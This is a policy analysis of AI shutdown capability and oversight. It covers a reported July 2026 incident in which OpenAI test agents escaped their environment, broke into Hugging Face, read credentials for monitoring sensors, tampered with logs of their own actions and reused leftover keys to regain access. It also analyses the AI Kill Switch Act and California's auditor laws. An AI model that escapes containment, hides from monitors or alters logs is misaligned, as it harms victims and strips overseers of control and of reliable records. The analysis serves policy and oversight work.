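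OpenAI could evidently interrupt its tests, but it restarted them before anyone had combined what different teams knew. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have".

### How long it took OpenAI to stop its models

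According to times OpenAI published, the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to hide its activity from the people trying to stop it, which is a reason to keep monitoring and shutdown controls on separate systems.

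By 20 July, responders had blocked anyone from launching the test again. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. But on 29 July, staff had to shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

This late discovery may be the most useful detail for an auditor, because someone who visited on 26 July and checked every model on the company's list could have certified a complete shutdown while one version was still available. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find every copy, even though it was trying hard, with its executives watching and outside experts helping.

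### Could OpenAI have ended the activity at Hugging Face?

Stopping the models would have helped a great deal. They ran on OpenAI's computers and sent commands over the internet, so the agents could not have decided on new steps without inference. But the agents had already left things behind on machines that OpenAI did not control. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had worked partly from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running. They had also used accounts on several other services.

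| What the agents had done | Who could end or undo it | If OpenAI stopped the models |
|---|---|---|
| Planned further steps | OpenAI | The planning would stop |
| Started programs on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | The programs could keep running |
| Taken over a program hosted on Modal | Modal or its customer | The program would stay open to misuse |
| Collected passwords and keys | The companies that issued them | They would work until revoked |

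On 19 July, agents using a different model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind on OpenAI's own network, and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the key still worked.

A shutdown switch at OpenAI could therefore have cut the intrusion short, but Hugging Face would still have had to clean its servers and replace its credentials. It would have done that work sooner and with less guesswork if OpenAI had known what its agents were doing and told Hugging Face on 11 July.

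### What an auditor could have found before July

An auditor could not reasonably have found the unknown software flaws that the agents used to escape, but could have found the gap in monitoring by comparing a list of tests in progress with a list of monitored ones. OpenAI already had automated systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

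OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders had an alert but let the run continue.

An auditor could also have asked who had the authority to stop a test and what evidence they needed to do so. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In late August it was still building a tool to find and halt tests of a given type across the company.

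An auditor who only watched staff stop a test would have learned much less. Staff could probably have stopped an ExploitGym run on request in June, and the auditor would have recorded a success. The weaknesses were in noticing the problem, judging how serious it was and finding every copy.

### Different abilities need different evidence

Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's incident support different conclusions about shutdown. Anthropic showed that a developer can end customer access to a hosted model. An auditor can check this fairly easily by timing how long it takes until requests fail on every route.

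No such demonstration exists for detecting and ending activity outside a developer's systems. In July, the victim detected the activity and ended it. Evidence that a developer could do this would include records of how quickly its staff recognised past incidents, and arrangements for warning other companies and helping them remove whatever an agent had left behind. A law that requires only a working switch, like the AI Kill Switch Act introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, could leave this ability largely unexamined.

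Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence from July. OpenAI invited two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and three researchers spent a total of six days on its premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excludes the decision on 27 June to let a run continue and the shutdown that began on 19 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the public account of how it stopped its models still comes from OpenAI.

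The researchers also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs of their own actions. Where possible, an auditor reconstructing a shutdown should therefore rely on records the agents could not have changed, such as those Hugging Face kept on its own platform. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. To investigate a shutdown, these experts would also need records of who received each alert and what those people decided to do.

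## The AI Kill Switch Act, which requires shutdown without routine audits

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would not require anyone to check that a company could stop its models until after the Secretary had issued an order.

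In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The U.S. House text exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

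This definition depends on who operates a model, regardless of who trained it, so it could include a cloud company that hosts another developer's model and earns $500 million from selling access. SB 1047 left it unclear whether anyone had to be able to shut down copies hosted this way.

The revenue test works badly for new models. The bill's phrase "such technology" could mean either a single model or a company's whole line of models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means a single model, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before 2027, and Anthropic had already released a successor by then. If it means the whole line, the bill would cover each new version immediately.

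The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would write the rules, could settle this. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. But the bill doesn't require CISA to update the definition of a covered incident, the event that allows the Secretary to issue an order.

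### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA's rule would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shut the technology down.

Companies already sell tools for the narrower kinds of stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs.

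The last item is harder to interpret because the bill doesn't define "shut down". It presumably means more than stopping inference, which is already on the list. It might include stopping a training run, which SB 1047 expressly required, but a company could argue that the bill covers only deployed models.

CISA would also have to consider requiring measures less drastic than shutdown for when there is a credible risk of an incident, but it could leave them out of the rule. These measures might include slowing a model, moving its work to a backup system, giving it less computing power, or disabling one capability, such as running code.

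The bill requires only the technical means to shut a model down. A company would not have to write a procedure, hold a drill or name a person who can use the switch. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, as saying that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". OpenAI's experience supports this view, since its staff could have stopped a suspicious test on 27 June but decided to let it run.

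The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA's standards for shutting down a model are voluntary and aren't due until 180 days after enactment. A company might therefore have to build its switch three months before it saw the government's advice on how to build one. CISA could address this by putting detailed requirements in the rule itself, or by adding the standards to the rule when it renews it a year later.

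### The emergency order and the check that follows it

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company would have to save the model's weights and telemetry, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

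| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company confirms that it has obeyed an order | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | Five days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Company petitions a federal appeals court | 60 days after the order |
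| Company fixes a technical defect without penalty | 30 days after discovery |
| Order expires | No limit |

The bill's 15-day deadline for incident reports is long. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, and a separate bill from Moran would allow seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion article on Lieu's website. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than five days, so a similar one could end before a report was due. The Secretary could act sooner after hearing from a victim or reading the news, but the bill doesn't guarantee an earlier warning.

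Once a company confirms that it has obeyed, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. This is stronger in one respect than SB 1047's yearly audit, because officials would examine a real shutdown and could compel testimony. But the officials might be seeing the company's systems for the first time, during an emergency, and could miss a copy of the model, as OpenAI's own staff did in July.

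CISA could demand documents and testimony to investigate a company's switch even when there is no emergency, but the bill doesn't require such investigations. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from public records laws, so a hospital choosing a supplier might never learn what CISA found.

A company could be fined up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for each day that it violated the emergency provisions. Asking the Secretary to reconsider an order does not suspend it, so a company that kept its model running during the reconsideration, which might take a full week, could owe up to $140 million.

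However, under the bill, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company receives an order on 1 November and shuts off its model everywhere except in one cloud region, where a software fault has disabled the switch since March. The company discovers the fault that day and needs 20 days to fix it. At $20 million a day, it could owe $400 million. Read literally, the clause reduces that to zero, because it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders.

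A court might reject that reading if a dangerous model were still running. Even so, the clause gives companies a reason not to test their switches. The 30 days begin only when someone discovers the defect, and a company that never tests its switch is unlikely to find one.

### Cases at the edge of the definitions

The bill does not cover a company that uses a model only internally and offers no other covered model to customers. It is less clear whether the bill covers the internal models of a company that also sells a covered model. The rule would apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an internal model that cost more than $100 million to develop fits the definition of covered technology. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties. That is probably closer to what the sponsors intended, but CISA could include internal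 models when it updates the definitions.

Lieu said on CNBC that the bill as written would not affect models with public weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but the text has no such exemption. It also lacks SB 1047's limit to copies the developer controls, although the phrase "of such covered entity" arguably excludes downloaded copies. Lieu's statement is still too broad, because a company that earned $500 million by hosting a public model on its own servers would seem to meet all of the bill's conditions.

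Under the bill, the Secretary could order a shutdown only if a covered incident had occurred. If tests showed that a model could help a criminal disable a power grid, but nobody had used it that way, the Secretary could not order a shutdown. Supporters sometimes describe this power more broadly. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text mentions credible risk only in connection with the gentler measures that CISA must consider for its rule. By contrast, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow an order based on an imminent catastrophic risk.

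However, a covered incident need not involve any harm. One kind requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but an incident also qualifies if a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred if a model was escaping control, but not if an obedient model was about to help someone commit a crime.

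*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that the bill handles badly. A medium-sized firm licenses a developer's weights, fine-tunes the model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the agent or the machines. The firm operates the agent but may earn far less than $500 million from it, in which case the bill would not cover the firm. An emergency order could then be given only to the developer, which could not carry it out.

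Officials could not count on cutting the electricity instead. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could legally cut the power quickly. They also note that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts.

### Would the July 2026 incident have counted?

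The Hugging Face break-in was one of the two events the sponsors cited when they introduced the bill, but it probably would not have been a covered incident. The definition covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the break-in occurred during an internal evaluation of its models' cyber capabilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

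The Secretary could reply that, for legal purposes, the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. This is a sensible reading of "red-teaming", but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which need not happen in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking the same structured test when they broke into the servers.

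There are other obstacles to applying the bill. The agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to pass the test, although OpenAI hadn't intended them to steal the answers from another company. Their attempts to tamper with logs fit the definition of concealment better, but the testing exclusion applies to those too. Most of the activity also came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so people might dispute whether the bill covered it at all.

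The exclusion has a legitimate purpose. Developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception to study them, and a duty to report every such result would discourage the research or overwhelm CISA with reports. Congress could still protect this research by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment. CISA's power to update definitions does not cover this one, so Congress would have to make the change in the bill.

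### The supporters' case

The sponsors' simplest argument is that no federal law requires developers to maintain a working shutdown capability. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that several companies have voluntarily agreed to show American authorities new AI tools before release, but this commitment does not require a kill switch. Developers have commercial reasons to build one, but weaker reasons to use it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", because shutting down a system costs a company money and may help its competitors. This is a good argument for letting someone other than the developer order a shutdown.

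Lieu's own argument, in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), is mainly about procedure. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using export law, which Lieu calls "a blunt trade instrument". Lieu says a dedicated law could set thresholds and intermediate measures in advance, and compares it with the government's powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars.

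Alan Rozenshtein, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, had identified the same gap before the bill was introduced. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

The bill would fill only part of that gap. In June, the government was concerned about the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and about possible foreign military users, and neither is clearly a covered incident. If the same situation arose after H.R. 9917 became law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would probably lack the power to act. The Commerce Department could use export law again, because the bill does not restrict the use of that law.

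Supporters also argue that a switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, said that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in higher-stakes markets. That seems plausible, since a bank may want to know that it can stop an agent making bad trades. The argument is less persuasive for the government's power to stop a model, because the same bank may worry that officials will stop one that is working well for it.

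The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The result is evidence of support for the switch, but it doesn't measure how many voters want a cabinet secretary to have authority over it.

### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who activates a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear on the first point. The developer could still stop its model at any time, and the Secretary could order it to do so after a covered incident.

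The bill is weaker on what an order would stop. An order could range from suspending one user to shutting down a model worldwide, and the bill says only that the Secretary's choice must be proportionate. In a related criticism, Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

The risk of misuse depends most on when the government can order a shutdown. The Secretary would need a covered incident, so Charles (2026) overstates the power in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by warning that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". But the definition of a loss of control is very broad. It includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. A shopping assistant that kept recommending expensive products because customers praised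 it for doing so might qualify.

An administration that disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could claim that the model was pursuing an unintended political goal. The company could object that the claim was false and that a shutdown would be disproportionate, and a court might well agree. Unless a court suspended the order in the meantime, the company would have to obey or risk penalties of $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on every order, but the bill sets no deadline.

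Congress has faced similar questions about communications networks. It considered letting the government disconnect traffic during national security emergencies but abandoned the idea after public protest in 2011, according to EPIC's *Executive Order Grants Authority to Seize Private Communications Facilities* (2012). *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, describes a later bill that would have limited the president's existing emergency power over communications by requiring congressional consent after 48 hours. The bill would also have required an independent report on every order and compensation for providers and their customers.

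H.R. 9917 has none of these protections. Compensation would be easier to justify for a customer who had done nothing wrong than for a company whose negligence had caused the incident. An expiry date, like the one in the FRONTIER Act's July text, would be the simplest addition and would force officials to justify a longer stop with new evidence.

### Dependence on the model and the danger of the switch itself

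O'Grady (2026) argues in the CyberScoop article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that the bill would build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems as they come to rely on AI agents. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. O'Grady concedes that the comparison has limits because a kill switch exposes nobody's messages. Andreessen Horowitz's comparison with an encryption backdoor is limited for the same reason.

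The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar argument about proposals for an internet kill switch. In *Internet Kill Switch*, he predicted that an error or a malicious hacker would be more likely to cause a shutdown than a presidential order. His argument is stronger for the internet than for AI models, because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. A company that hosts a model can already turn it off, so the bill would mostly require companies to maintain and extend controls that attackers can already target.

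The danger would grow if the switch were part of the hardware. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker who blocked that message could halt every model and anything else running on those chips. H.R. 9917 doesn't require this design, and CISA would be wise not to choose it.

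A justified order could also do damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted the concern that businesses might not be able to keep operating after a government-ordered stop. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability, but the clause on emergency orders has no such requirement. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the text doesn't mention hospitals that would lose access to the model. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence, and could require companies to keep a list of critical customers to warn before a shutdown.

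O'Grady also fears that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if companies must keep a remote off switch ready. Those governments already have reason to worry, since the June directive cut off customers worldwide without any such law. The Act's current definition of a loss of control is too broad to reassure them, though a clear statute with narrow grounds for a shutdown order might.

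Instead of the bill, O'Grady would prefer mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These might prevent some incidents, but none would stop a model that was already causing harm.

### What a yearly audit would add and what it might cost

Under H.R. 9917, a company could go years without anyone outside it checking whether its kill switch works. Goryachev reports that OpenAI has told 31 members of Congress it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The bill would not require anyone to test that system or to check whether OpenAI's staff meet its current 30-minute limit for verifying an alert.

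A yearly audit by an outside body would turn the 30-day clause, which now protects a company that has never looked for faults, into a deadline for repairs. In the example of the faulty cloud region, an auditor who tested the switch in June would probably have found the fault five months before the order. The company would then have had 30 days to fix it or face fines of up to $2 million a day.

An audit would also help the government verify that a company had complied with a shutdown order. Officials could start from last year's audited list of systems and test results instead of a list the company had put together in a crisis. The audited list might be out of date, but officials could compare the two and look first at where they differ.

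The cost is uncertain because such audits barely exist yet. As a rough illustration, six auditors working for eight weeks would spend 1,920 hours and cost $960,000 at $500 an hour. Another 1,000 hours of work by the company's own staff, at $300 an hour, would bring the total to about $1.3 million. That is about 0.25% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less than the maximum fine for a single day's violation.

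Testing a complete shutdown would cost a large company much more than a smaller one. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model would lose up to about $57,000 in revenue for each hour the model was off, while one that earns $50 billion would lose up to about $5.7 million. Customers would have losses too. An auditor would therefore usually test one region or group of accounts at a time, which could miss a fault that appears only when everything stops together.

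CISA might be able to require companies to test their switches as part of maintaining a shutdown capability. It would have a weaker legal basis for making them hire outside auditors, because the bill mentions no such duty. Congress could add one to H.R. 9917 or to the separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that Lieu is drafting. Lieu's new bill would have to explicitly include the shutdown capability in its audits, or companies could be audited without anyone checking the switch.

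## California's 2026 auditor rules and its return to the shutdown question

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI developers. Nine days later, he told state officials to study whether developers should have to build a kill switch and let outside bodies check it regularly. SB 1047 also combined a shutdown duty with outside checks. California has not yet adopted such a requirement, and neither of the new laws requires a developer to hire an auditor.

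### Why California began with the auditors

California legislators had tried several times to require outside audits. In *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists bills on frontier models, companion chatbots and health-care software that lost their audit clauses. By July 2026, no bill with such a clause had become law. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply and how they stay independent. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups had made much the same complaint, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

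The September laws set some of those rules before anyone has to hire an auditor. MLex (2026) described them as a first step towards audit requirements. The Government Operations Agency, which would also have written SB 1047's audit rules, will run both schemes.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of independent verification organisations, which the agency will certify as expert in assessing the risks of AI models. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a person, partnership, university, nonprofit or company apply. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain how it does so, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

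AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with more routine work called covered AI audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

California law doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, so a covered audit would examine this ability only if a developer had promised something about shutdown in its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. A verification organisation could examine shutdown as part of a broader risk assessment, but only if the developer agreed. SB 813 gives these organisations no right of access to a developer's staff, records or systems.

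### Rules on independence

Under SB 813, a verification organisation may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that make the payment depend on the result. Its operations and management must also be independent of the company, and the company must not control its conclusions.

AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also bars them from conducting an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

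An earlier version of the job rule, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), was stricter. It would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final law, an auditor could apparently start negotiating a job with the developer within days of signing the audit report. The general conflict rule might still prevent a former employee from auditing the company, but someone would have to judge each case. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend would be especially useful here because so few people have the necessary skills.

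AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. The state's Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints about them instead. This keeps them from facing two overlapping sets of rules, but the board has far more experience with financial statements than with computing clusters.

### Standards, complaints and the reason to volunteer

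SB 813 contains no technical standards. The agency must consider existing standards, consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and publish its criteria. The July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, for minimum compliance and for better practice. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI. The final law dropped the commission and left each organisation to propose its own methods. Two certified organisations could therefore examine the same shutdown switch in different ways, one by reading the procedure and the other by asking staff to carry it out.

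AB 1405 requires registered auditors to give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the auditors followed the law's provisions. The agency may adopt further regulations.

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, such as certifying a test that never took place, through the agency's website. Auditors can't retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. For verification organisations, SB 813 requires procedures for suspending or ending certification. These must take account of failings such as misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

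The registry may be expensive for a small profession. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If twenty auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year, which could exclude the nonprofits that do much of this work today. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from the state budget.

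SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary. One reason to volunteer is that an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model. The 2025 version of the bill offered a much stronger incentive, a presumption against liability for developers with certified models. That would have encouraged more companies to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

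### What Newsom ordered on 18 September

*Executive Order N-9-26*, issued by the Governor of California, first sets earlier deadlines for carrying out the two new laws. The agency must publish its requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and set up the registry by 1 December 2027, thirteen months before AB 1405's. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, because an executive order can't change a date in a statute.

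The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The recommendations had to address the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four proposals:

- placing verification organisations on site at all large frontier developers, to conduct periodic audits and evaluations
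- having developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified, against standards that a verification organisation considers adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that it works
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recently reported ones.

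The third proposal would cover the period that the AI Kill Switch Act does not, after a company builds a switch and before the government needs it. Ongoing checks would also be better than SB 1047's yearly audit, because a switch that works in March can fail in April if engineers add a new research cluster without connecting it to the switch.

However, the order doesn't define a kill switch. It doesn't specify whether the switch has to stop training as well as inference, who may use it, or whether it has to work on copies of the model that a cloud company hosts.

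The second proposal has a different weakness. If each verification organisation decides which standards are adequate, a developer can choose the organisation with the easiest ones.

### The advisers and their recommendations

On 23 September, Newsom named four advisers to help carry out his AI executive order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman helped lead product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and was the White House's first chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and on legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House science office. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology, advised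 the US AI Safety Institute. Goldman said the hardest questions are who verifies a developer's safety claims and "whether a model can be reliably shut down".

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, two days after the deadline. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends requiring companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

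Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Such a demonstration is an operating test, which goes further than the design test an auditor performs by reading a protocol. A bill would still have to specify who watches the demonstration, how often it takes place and how much of the developer's system it covers.

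The same article describes the state's emergency power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Limiting the power to refusals would reduce the risk of political misuse, but officials would need a quick way to decide whether a company that was slow to act had refused. A company that stopped a model everywhere on the state's orders would also cut off users outside California, such as a hospital in Ohio.

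Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, a shorter deadline than the 72 hours in SB 1047. The change might have made little difference to Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role within a day or so of discovering it. The wider definition of an incident could matter more. If it covered agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in May, although an early report helps only if someone in the state government understands it.

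Most of the remaining recommendations concern oversight more generally:

- licensing verification organisations, with power to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise
- considering whether state officials should assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies choose them
- letting the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development
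- extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees
- adding a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

The surcharge probably wouldn't pay for much. If ten developers each spent $2 million a year on auditors, a 10% surcharge would raise $2 million a year. That is 2% of SB 1047's threshold for covering a single model, which was $100 million in computing costs.

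None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom had suggested a special session in September. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

### What returned from the vetoed bill

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Order N-9-26 (September 2026) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
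|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required | Under study | Required, with a demonstration |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Ongoing verification | Independent verification |
| Who could force a shutdown | A court | Not specified | State officials, in an emergency |
| State approval of auditors | None | Certification | Revocable licence |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Not specified | Possibly the state |

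The order brings back SB 1047's shutdown duty and outside check. It also brings back CalCompute, which SB 1047 included plans for, according to LegiPlex. It adds on-site verifiers, a state power to order a shutdown, and limits on AI that designs AI. It omits SB 1047's separate duty on cloud operators.

The November proposals are stricter than SB 1047 in several respects. For example, they would let officials order a shutdown directly, whereas the 2024 bill would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction.

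Newsom's explanation is that the risks have become real. His order cites apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI, and agents that defeated security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. It also cites company leaders' calls for stricter regulation and Congress's failure to act. This is consistent with part of his veto message, which allowed that California might need to act alone. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, calls the order a "change of tune" and attributes it to growing public alarm, including over a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone. She also notes that Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028.

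The new evidence is a good reason to reconsider a shutdown duty, whatever Newsom's political motives. But it doesn't address his first objection to SB 1047, that a law aimed at the largest models would miss small, dangerous ones. Two years later, the order's proposal for on-site verifiers covers only "large frontier developers", a category based on revenue and training compute. The order's preamble credits SB 53 and the 2025 expert report but omits SB 1047.

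Others think the kill switch is getting too much attention. *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), a commentary in the Santa Monica Daily Press, argued that the state would need more than a kill switch to keep AI under control. OpenAI's experience in July supports this.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors acknowledge the pressure to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, Lost Coast Outpost reported.

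SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove auditors' financial incentive to write lenient reports. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%. The harsh report then costs the firm an expected $600,000 in revenue, even though its fee for the current audit is fixed.

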